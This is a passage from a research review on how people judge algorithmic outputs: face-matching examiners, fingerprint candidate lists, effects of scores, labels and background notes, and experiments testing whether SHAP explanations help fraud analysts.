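Examiners were rarely both confident and wrong, giving the highest same-person rating to different people in about 0.9% of judgements. Super-recognisers tend to use the scale differently. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 37 super-recognisers who took a very hard forensic proficiency test were about as accurate overall as forensic examiners. But they decided quickly, with high confidence, and leaned towards answering "same person", while examiners were slow and leaned neither way. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*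 (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident end and that examiners agreed with one another more. A tendency to say "same person" is a serious drawback in a reviewer of ranked lists, because the right person is often missing from them.

Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, extended this work to harder images by testing 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on faces partly hidden by masks, and found that both had an advantage. Like the test by Phillips and colleagues, this was a face-matching task and did not measure how examiners handle a long list of candidates.

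### Why two separate judgements beat one

Phillips and colleagues got their best result by combining one examiner with the best algorithm, which gave a median AUC of 1.0. They converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair. This combination was more accurate than the average of two examiners, and it took four examiners to reach the same median without an algorithm. Adding the weakest algorithm to an examiner did not help.

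Averaging an examiner's rating with an algorithm's score works when their errors differ. Suppose a pair shows different people. The examiner correctly rates it −3, while the algorithm's score converts to a mistaken +2. The average is −0.5, which still correctly indicates different people. On another pair, the algorithm's score may offset the examiner's mistake.

The examiners in the study judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's answers, and the researchers averaged the two afterwards. If the examiner in the example had first seen the +2 and moved from −3 to +1, the average would have been +1.5, and the mistake would have remained. The study therefore doesn't show that examiners do best when they can see the software's answer.

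Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. Seeing these decisions improved people's accuracy, but they consistently did worse than the system alone would have. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs of faces that most people find easy (human accuracy above 89%).

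To get the benefit Phillips and colleagues found, an organisation would have to record the examiner's judgement before revealing the software's. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that investigators combine judgements in this way. Combining them this way would also be harder with a ranked list than with the pairs in the study, because the examiner already knows that the software scored everyone on the list highly. The candidates' scores may also differ too little to add much to the examiner's judgement.

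### Blurred probes

Most of these experiments used good photographs. Merino and colleagues tested probes with very few pixels. They paired a sharp arrest photograph with a second one that they had shrunk and enlarged again, and asked 100 untrained people whether the two showed the same person. Each participant judged 320 pairs, with 15 seconds for each. The researchers made the task difficult by choosing same-person pairs with low similarity scores and different-person pairs with high ones. They also gave the pairs to a face recognition algorithm.

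| Pixels between the pupils | People's answers correct | People's certainty | Algorithm's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty figure counts a definite yes or no as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. From 30 to 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell by more than 15 points, while their certainty fell by about two points. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is good enough to use, at least for people without training.

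Merino and colleagues describe the result at 5 pixels as below chance, but people could score that low without being systematically misled. Participants were allowed to answer "unsure", which was never correct, so a cautious participant who could see nothing useful would score below 50%. The choice of difficult pairs may also have lowered the score.

At 10 pixels, the algorithm was still right about 95% of the time, while untrained people performed close to chance. A reviewer working at that resolution would probably reject many correct matches and accept many wrong ones. The algorithm would probably be less accurate on real surveillance stills, because the faces in the test were well lit, looked straight at the camera and were degraded only in resolution.

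Specialists' accuracy also depends on image quality. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues (2015) that paired studio photographs with surveillance images of varying quality. The 17 forensic experts were right on 94 to 99% of the pairs with the best surveillance images and 45 to 54% of those with the worst.

### What training improves

Experience alone does not seem to improve accuracy. In the Australian experiment, accuracy was unrelated to years of service among both ordinary passport staff and examiners. Staff who check lists rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little to learn from.

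The examiners may have done better for reasons other than their training. The passport office had no formal test for choosing them, but people who were good at the task may have been more likely to stay in the job. The examiners also discussed cases with other specialists and received feedback, both of which have improved accuracy in other experiments. White and colleagues add that nobody had tested the published training guidelines for facial comparison, and that some recommended methods had turned out not to work.

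Six minutes of training did raise novices' accuracy in Towler (2021), by 6%, or about half of the experts' advantage. The novices learned to concentrate on the features that skilled examiners find most useful, the ears and marks such as scars, freckles and blemishes. Telling people to look at less useful features brought no benefit. The training worked best when the ears and marks were clearly visible, so it will help a detective less when the probe image is blurred or shows a face under a hood.

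Stewart and Kukucka put professional examiners' average error rate in simulated searches at around 30%, and consider it unclear whether training can meaningfully improve face matching. The evidence for selecting staff by ability is stronger, because individuals differ widely and the differences persist from one test to the next. White and colleagues therefore recommend using scores on realistic tests to choose staff, which would cost little.

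### How many users had any training

Many people who ran real face searches had no training. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies that had used outside face search services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using the services without requiring training. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches before they required any. At the FBI, 196 staff had used one such service, and only 10 of them had completed face recognition training.

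By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training. GAO later told Congress that, of the other five, two were still using the services without requiring training and three had stopped using them.

The rules have since become stricter. In December 2023 the FBI adopted a policy requiring training for everyone who uses these services. In June 2024 the investigations branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement introduced a process to ensure that only trained staff can open an account with Clearview AI, with a yearly review. The office that runs US border crossings let its two services expire and created an online course for staff who plan to use face recognition. GAO has marked its recommendations on these points as implemented, but it has not published a new count of trained users.

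Even a complete count would show only who had taken a course. The federal figures also leave out state and local police, who made the arrest in the Williams case. Naser and colleagues report that most operators in Italy, where the police use a single national system, are not experts in face matching.

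## How position, scores and background details change the judgement

Participants in the Australian passport experiment saw only the faces. On a real list, a candidate's position, score or criminal record might change how a reviewer judges the same face or print.

A position effect is a change in someone's judgement of a candidate caused by the candidate's place on the list. It is hard to see in ordinary casework because the top candidate usually also looks most like the probe, so researchers have to show people the same candidate in different places and compare their judgements.

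### A hidden test of fingerprint examiners

Dror and Wertheim did this with 23 working fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in a study. The examiners logged in to a remote comparison system and received the test searches as part of their normal work. The secrecy matters because people who know they are in a study may behave differently, and may not believe the scores and rankings they see.

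The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality, since clear prints leave little room for interpretation. For each mark, they searched the fingerprints of just over 3,000 people and kept a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They made five versions of every list: one with the true match at the top, one with it in second or third place, one with it in eighth or fifteenth place, one with it at the bottom, and one without it. Different examiners received different versions for the same mark, and most received the version without the match.

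Each examiner had to compare the mark with every candidate and answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". This produced 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved the true match. Examiners missed the true match 27% of the time, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. Its place on the list made no statistically significant difference:

| Place of the true match | Share missed |
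|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

Position could still have had a small effect that the study didn't detect. The published percentages imply that examiners missed 241 of 920 matches (26.2%) at the top of the list and 261 of 912 (28.6%) in lower positions. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower miss rate in the lower positions to one about six percentage points higher.

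Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print appeared lower down. They also spent more time per candidate on lists of 10 than on lists of 20.

Examiners made more errors on quick comparisons, and this link was stronger below first place. In Dror and Wertheim's statistical model, when examiners spent twice as long on a true match, the odds of missing it were about a third lower if it was further down the list, but only about a fifth lower if it was at the top (assuming the model uses natural logarithms). A hurried examiner was therefore more likely to miss a match in a lower place than the same match in first place.

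Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners missed more matches because they spent less time on lower candidates. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they spent less time. The miss rate was almost identical at the top and bottom of the list, but it should have been clearly higher at the bottom if haste there had caused many extra misses. The link between time and misses could also run the other way, because an examiner who starts to see a match has a reason to keep looking, while one who sees nothing moves on.

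Dror and Wertheim also ran a similar experiment with new prints, changing both the order and the scores. The position of the true match again had no significant effect on misses, and this time it had none on comparison time either. On lists that kept their original scores, longer comparisons were associated with more misses. The finding that examiners look longest at the top candidate therefore comes from one large experiment, and a second experiment did not replicate it.

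If the software usually ranks the right print first, an examiner with limited time should look hardest at the top of the list. But Gibb and Riemen warn that when 95% of hits are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. The examiners in the hidden test could not skip any, because their procedures required a decision on every candidate. Position could matter more in the laboratories that let examiners stop once they have found a match.

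### Wrong identifications near the top

Position seemed to matter more for false identifications. Examiners made 49 in the main experiment, mostly of candidates listed first or second.

Many of these false identifications may have been accidental clicks. In 37 cases, the examiner had marked two or more candidates on the same list as identifications, although a list could contain only one true match. Dror and Wertheim attributed this to double clicks or pressing the wrong button. They hesitated to discard the cases, because an examiner might also click carelessly on a candidate they already expected to match, so they analysed the data with and without them. Without the 37 cases, 12 false identifications remained, or about one for every 300 lists. These also clustered near the top, though the pattern was no longer statistically significant for the lists of 20.

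Similarity, as well as position, may explain the clustering. The software had ranked the wrong candidates by similarity, so those near the top probably looked most like the mark. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some false identifications, including all four on the 20-candidate lists, occurred on lists that also contained the true match, usually further down. But the wrong candidates near the top look just as similar when the true match is also on the list, and an examiner who failed to recognise it could still have picked the most similar of the others. There were also very few of these cases, and the four on the 20-candidate lists disappear once possible clerical errors are removed.

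In another experiment, which offers somewhat better evidence, Dror and Wertheim shuffled the candidates on some lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. Examiners made 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top. On lists of 10, they made more false identifications when the order was shuffled, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. Dror and Wertheim did not report whether errors on the shuffled lists alone clustered near the top, and 31 errors were too few to analyse how order and position interacted.

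The low error rate is weak evidence of how accurate examiners are in real searches, because a gallery of 3,000 people contains few close non-matches. Dror and Wertheim could not tell how many more mistakes examiners would make with candidates from a gallery of tens of millions.

### Scores on fingerprint lists

To test the effect of scores, Dror and Wertheim stretched the range on some lists, making high scores higher and low ones lower. If examiners relied on scores, this should have changed their decisions. Stretching the scores had no significant overall effect on misses in either of the two experiments that included it.

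Examiners may still have paid some attention to the scores. In one experiment they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. In the other they missed fewer true matches when the score was high, and Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners sometimes deferred to it. However, software usually gives high scores to prints that look similar, so on lists that kept their original order, an examiner who ignored the scores might behave the same way.

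Later writers have made these results sound stronger than they are. Gibb and Riemen cite the journal version of the study for the claim that both position and score can influence judgements, although the experiments found no overall effect of scores on misses. Stewart and Kukucka write that the researchers randomised the order of the results, and that examiners more often called the top print a match, whether or not it was one. In the main experiment, the researchers moved only the true match, and examiners identified it about as often in first place (73.8%) as in last place (73.7%), while false identifications were more common near the top.

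### Scores beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment tested how scores affect face comparisons, using 149 American adults with no known expertise. Participants compared a surveillance still of a robber with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to him from 1 to 7, and then said which one, if any, was the same man. The researchers had found the candidates through an image search for lookalikes, so the right answer was presumably "none of them".

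The researchers assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates at random, but participants believed that face recognition software had produced them.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The last column covers the 110 people who picked somebody. They rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but were no more likely to choose it as the culprit.

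Even the effect on ratings may not come from the scores. The candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, and only the faces changed places. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants rated the first face higher because of its score or because it came first.

The result for choices is also uncertain. With 110 choices, the margin of error on each percentage is about nine points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. All three scores were also fairly high. People might have chosen a candidate marked 98 more often if it had appeared next to one marked 40, but the experiment didn't include such a list.

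### A note about past crimes

The same people did a similar task with biographical notes in place of scores. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one was already in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the notes at random and kept the faces in a fixed order, so neither the faces nor their positions can explain the result.

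Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with similar past crimes, 26.2% chose the man in prison and 22.6% chose the Coast Guard veteran. The note about past crimes therefore roughly doubled a candidate's chance of being picked. If the participants who correctly answered "none of them" are included, about 29% of the group accused a man whom the researchers had randomly labelled as a repeat offender.

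The note had less effect on how similar the faces looked. Participants gave the man with past crimes an average similarity rating of 3.53, compared with 3.14 for the veteran and 3.22 for the prisoner, and the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people may have chosen him because he seemed more likely to be the robber, without seeing a much closer resemblance. If a criminal record influences an examiner's match, a detective who treats the match and the record as separate evidence counts the record twice.

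More than a quarter of the participants who picked somebody picked the man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time, which suggests that many participants read carelessly. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that people noticed the word "prison" but missed the dates. When participants were later tested on what they remembered, only 14% made fewer than two errors. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis and argue that inattention probably weakened the effects. A professional might read the notes more carefully, which could help when a note clears a candidate but would not necessarily reduce the influence of a criminal record.

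This experiment does not show that notes influence people more than scores do. The men in the score task were all White and those in the notes task were all Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and they may rely more on other information when a comparison is hard. The difference between the tasks could therefore come from race, the kind of information, or both. None of the lists included the right man, so the experiment also could not measure how often a misleading note would draw people away from him.

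### "Same" and "different" labels

Some systems state whether two faces match, rather than only giving a score. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing such a statement first affects people's own decisions. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw a "same person" or "different people" label on each pair, which they believed came from a computer or another human. The others saw no labels. Each pair carried both labels equally often across the booklets, so the labels contained no useful information.

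| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

The labels had almost no effect on overall accuracy, but they changed how willing people were to answer "same", whether or not the pair matched.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one of the answers. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people accept and F the share of different-person pairs that they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are then

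d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people distinguish the two kinds of pair better, and a higher c means that they require more resemblance before answering "same". With the "same" label, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of about 0.05. With the "different" label, d′ is about 1.37 and c about 0.27. The difference in d′ was within the margin of error, so people could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label. The difference in c was outside the margin of error, which means that people who saw the "same" label required less resemblance before answering "same".

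The label moved the volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. Before the test, though, 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a face, compared with only 8% of those asked about computers.

Overall accuracy stayed level only because half the pairs matched, whereas nearly all the candidates on a ranked list are wrong. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 candidates, 50 of them right, and accept them at the rates in the table. Without labels, they would accept 35 right candidates and about 180 wrong ones. With a "same" label on every candidate, they would accept 36 right ones and about 240 wrong ones.

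Howard and colleagues were following up *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), which tested whether people can disregard labels. Thirty students judged pairs of faces with labels that were mostly correct, and were told to ignore the labels. They were still more accurate when the label was correct, getting 81% of same-person pairs right, compared with 72% when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, the figures were 69% and 61%.

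Another thirty students were told to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong. Wrong labels reduced their accuracy more than that of the group that tried to ignore the labels. Their accuracy dropped from 85% to 66% on same-person pairs and from 70% to 48% on different-person pairs.

In a further experiment, Fysh and Bindemann let a third group of students get used to a reliable system by showing them no wrong labels for the first two-thirds of the session. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on same-person pairs was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, and accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 points lower. The 39-point figure is rough, because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label in that part of the test. The result still suggests a problem for anyone checking the output of very accurate software, because they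 also see long runs of correct answers before an error.

### Numbers in place of verdicts

A score shows a reviewer whether a pair was close to the threshold, which a bare verdict does not. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by showing Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 10% of which were of different people, along with the output of a real face recognition system. One group saw similarity scores and the other saw "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only verdicts leaned more towards answering "same" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

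The software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) included some wrong verdicts. Its 75 lay participants saw a verdict on every pair and a similarity percentage on half of them. Adding the percentage raised accuracy by only 1.13 points. It helped when the software was right but did not help people overrule wrong verdicts. Participants were about 29 points less accurate on pairs with wrong verdicts, though some of those pairs may simply have been harder for both people and software.

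In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues described the same software to participants as 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between the descriptions, so stating an accuracy figure may do little to make people more careful.

People seem to rely more on software's verdicts when they can see less for themselves. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan and colleagues, 2022) found that the verdicts swayed people more when the faces wore masks. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave their own answer, saw the verdict of software that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The verdicts improved accuracy most when people had seen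 the faces for only two seconds. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at all three durations, even though participants had already given their own answer. A detective comparing a blurred still with a long list of candidates has both a poor view and limited time.

### Which effects hold for professionals

The influence of "same" and "different" labels is the best supported of these effects, because several teams have found it with different faces and instructions. All of the labelling experiments above used lay people, so their results apply most directly to the many face-search users who have no training in comparing faces. Specialist facial examiners may be less easily swayed towards "same". Stewart and Kukucka cite some evidence that examiners decide more cautiously than novices, but it comes from accuracy tests without labels.

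The evidence on how background details affect professionals comes from other forensic work. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. After learning that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In another study, DNA analysts reached different opinions of the same sample if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. In a 2019 experiment, background information affected crime scene investigators as much as students. A criminal record beside a photograph would therefore probably influence some trained face reviewers too, though the size of the effect could differ from that in the lay experiment.

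Of these effects, only position has direct evidence from professionals working with ranked lists. There is fairly good evidence that fingerprint examiners make most of their false identifications near the top of the list, but weaker evidence that the position itself causes them. The experiments do not show that examiners miss more true matches overall when those matches are lower in the list. The evidence therefore gives some support to proposals to shuffle lists, but little to proposals to hide scores, because a displayed number has not been shown to change which candidate fingerprint examiners, or lay people looking at faces, choose.

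None of these experiments tested fraud analysts or engineers. Position may matter more on a bank's list, because its staff may run out of time before they review the customers near the bottom.

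## Whether showing the factors behind a score helps

A score or a "match" label doesn't tell a reviewer why a candidate was ranked where it was. Tools for detecting fraud and money laundering often list the factors that raised or lowered each score. In experiments, these lists have made fraud analysts more confident, but researchers have not found that the lists lead to better decisions.

### From a risk score to a list of cases

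For banks that investigate as many top-scoring customers as their staff can handle, Google Cloud suggests adjusting how many they investigate by checking how often the lowest-scoring of these cases lead to anything. If hardly any do, the bank is investigating too many customers, and if half do, it is probably missing similar cases just below the cutoff.

Google Cloud also gives an example of how to read the factors behind a customer's score. Unusually rapid movement of funds contributes 0.8, unusual card payments contribute 0.4, and unusual outgoing wire transfers contribute −0.2. Google Cloud advises starting with the rapid movement of funds and then considering the card payments. It says the wire transfers probably don't need inspection, because they lowered the score. Skipping them saves time if the model is right about them, but an investigator who does so won't find out if it is wrong.

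Some banks show analysts the factors that raised a customer's suspicion score but hide those that lowered it (the negative contributions), because investigators find them hard to use.

In card fraud review, people may never see the highest-scored transactions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes an online retailer whose software scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves transactions below 500 (82.1% of them) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules pick out, so most of their work is on cases where the model is least certain.

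### How SHAP divides a score

Many of these factor lists use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had won it together. In a fraud tool, the factors take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between a case's score and a baseline, usually the average score. The share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

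Here d is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i. v(S) is the average score the model would give if only the factors in S were known. The second bracket is the change in that score from adding factor i to S. The first bracket weights each set so that the sum is the average change over all possible orders of adding the factors.

Suppose a model uses only two factors, a new delivery address and a new device, and has a baseline score of 0.30. The address alone would raise the score to 0.40, the device alone to 0.45, and both together to 0.75. The address adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the device, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The device adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.45, the gap between the baseline and the final score.

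An analyst who sees "new address: 0.20" can't tell that the address would have added only 0.10 on its own. The other 0.10 is its share of the combined effect of the new address and new device, which the formula splits evenly between the two factors.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every possible set of factors. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used card-payment data with 54 factors, which can form about 18 quadrillion sets. SHAP is a family of methods for getting Shapley values without trying every set. A general version, KernelSHAP, tries a sample of sets, fills in the missing factors with substitute values, and fits a simple additive formula to the resulting scores. TreeSHAP is a faster version for models built from decision trees.

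### Why one case ranks above another

Shapley values add up, so they can also account for the order of two cases. Suppose a fraud model with a baseline of 0.30 puts case A just above case B:

| | Case A | Case B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New delivery address | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Unusually large order | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| Several orders within an hour | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
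| Score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

The baseline cancels out, and the gap between the scores is the sum of the gaps between the factors:

0.82 − 0.78 = 0.20 − 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.04

Case A ranks first only because of its address. The other two factors make case B look more suspicious, but an analyst who saw only the factors for case A could not know this.

*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) warns that this kind of subtraction is correct only when the data are rankable. It would fail for people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can produce that pattern. A list sorted by a single score can't contain such a cycle.

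The factor that adds most to a score may have little effect on the rank. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of eight college applicants whose scores are weighted 40% on school grades, 40% on test results and 20% on an essay. Sorting them by the essay alone gives the same top four, in the same order, as sorting by the full score. Only the essay separates the first six applicants, because their grades and test results add up to the same total.

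*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) gives a similar example. In it, the factor that adds most to the first article's score can fall to its lowest possible value and the article will still rank first. Another factor adds nothing to an article's score, but changing its value would reorder the list.

### What an analyst can verify

The analyst in the worked example can confirm from the account that the delivery address is new, but not that 0.25 is the right figure for it. To check that the figure describes the model correctly, someone would have to run the model many times with and without the address. Even if the figure is correct in that sense, a new address may not be such a strong sign of fraud. Checking that would require fraud rates for many orders that differ mainly in whether the address is new.

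The figure also depends on what the method substitutes for a factor it removes, a choice the analyst never sees. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the substitute, including zero, the average value, values from random other cases and values from similar cases. Each gives a valid set of Shapley values, but the address might get 0.25 from one and 0.15 from another.

Different explanation methods can pick different factors for the same model's scores. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used several methods to pick the six most important of 111 factors for each transaction. SHAP and a similar method called TreeInterpreter agreed on only about three of the six (53%).

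Analysts can sometimes tell that a display is wrong when they know the underlying records. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences committed by the same person. For each offence, their software listed the 20 past crimes most likely to be linked to it, with coloured cells showing how much each of five factors had contributed. A separate chart compared the crimes on these factors, and the analysts noticed that its data were wrong because it showed facts about crimes they were examining. They would have had no similar way to tell if a factor had been given the wrong weight.

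Eye-tracking showed that the analysts looked most often at the case numbers, which they used to find the crimes in other databases. They looked next most often at the offender's method and the location. They also spent time checking recorded behaviour that did not come from the model. The study did not measure whether the analysts linked the right crimes.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

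Jesus and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who reviewed payments for an online retailer. The 1,300 transactions came from the uncertain middle band of scores, and the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts first judged 200 transactions using only the payment details and history. They then judged 200 with the model's score, and finally 900 with the score and the six largest factors. Red marked factors that raised the score and green marked those that lowered it. SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME each supplied the factors for 300 of these 900 transactions. LIME explains a score by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case.

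With only the payment details, the analysts were right 62% of the time. Adding the score made them about 15 seconds faster per transaction but cut their accuracy to 51%, about the same as random guessing. With explanations, they were right 57% to 60% of the time, but this gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. For SHAP, the gain was 8.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

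Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and three analysts, but made it more like the analysts' normal work. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which is the actual rate among cases that analysts review. The analysts could pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they can in their job. They judged 500 new transactions in each condition.

The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One showed factors picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp. If these had worked as well as real explanations, the benefit of the real ones could not have come from their content.

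The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what the retailer would have earned with perfect ones. Approving a fraud counted as a loss of three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud. Blocking a legitimate purchase counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because the customer might pay another way or come back later. A legitimate purchase was worth four times its price, since a satisfied customer would probably buy again. The percentage lost, which the researchers call dollar regret, is therefore

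(3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 | Time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP factors | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
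| With TreeInterpreter factors | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME factors | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random factors | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

None of the real explanations significantly changed the money lost or the accuracy, compared with showing the score alone. The analysts took about 16 seconds longer per transaction with SHAP and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. The analysts' results with random or irrelevant factors were similar to those with real ones.

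The analysts nevertheless felt surer of their decisions when they saw real explanations. The share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than ten percentage points higher than when they saw only the score. Fake explanations did not raise their confidence in this way, so the analysts could apparently tell that the factors in them were poor. But real explanations did not improve their decisions any more than fake ones did.

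This experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Each condition included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, but the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much people differ, because it included only three analysts, all from one company.

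### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that earlier experiment as finding a significant gain. The experiments conflict more clearly over the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by about six in 2024.

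The share of fraud in the sample explains some of the difference. The analysts approved most transactions in both experiments, which lowers accuracy far more when half the transactions are fraudulent. If the 2021 analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases at a fraud rate of 15%, we estimate that they would have been right 77% of the time with the payment details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. Explanations would then have looked better than the payment details alone, although the analysts' error rates for fraudulent and legitimate transactions had not changed.

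This calculation doesn't explain why the score helped in 2024, since it would still have lowered accuracy in 2021. The earlier drop may have been partly chance. It counted as significant only because the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm, twice the usual level. Practice or tiredness could also have affected the results, because in both experiments the analysts saw the transactions alone first, then the score, then the explanations.

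Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well analysts do this job. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition of the 2024 experiment. But if frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would lose the retailer about 13% of its possible earnings, more than the analysts lost in any condition. The 2024 experiment is therefore the better guide to whether explanations help a retailer, though it is too small to rule out every benefit.

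### Eight versions of the same explanation

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the explanations had failed because they were the wrong kind. They compared eight versions of Shapley values against giving no explanation, and collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well.

The cases came from real card payments and four public datasets on credit, income and health in pregnancy. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest factors and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the underlying data. For each case they decided whether it was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The screen stayed the same throughout, and participants did not know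 which version they were seeing.

No version of the explanation measurably improved accuracy. The eight odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. An odds ratio divides the odds of a correct answer with an explanation by the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. These estimates don't rule out a real effect. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the best version could have made them right about 71% to 84% of the time.

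Several of the eight versions raised confidence. The version that fills in missing factors from similar cases had the largest odds ratio, 1.58. If people had reported strong confidence in half their decisions without an explanation, they would have reported it in about 61% with this version. Two versions had little or no measurable effect, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.11, so showing factors does not always raise confidence.

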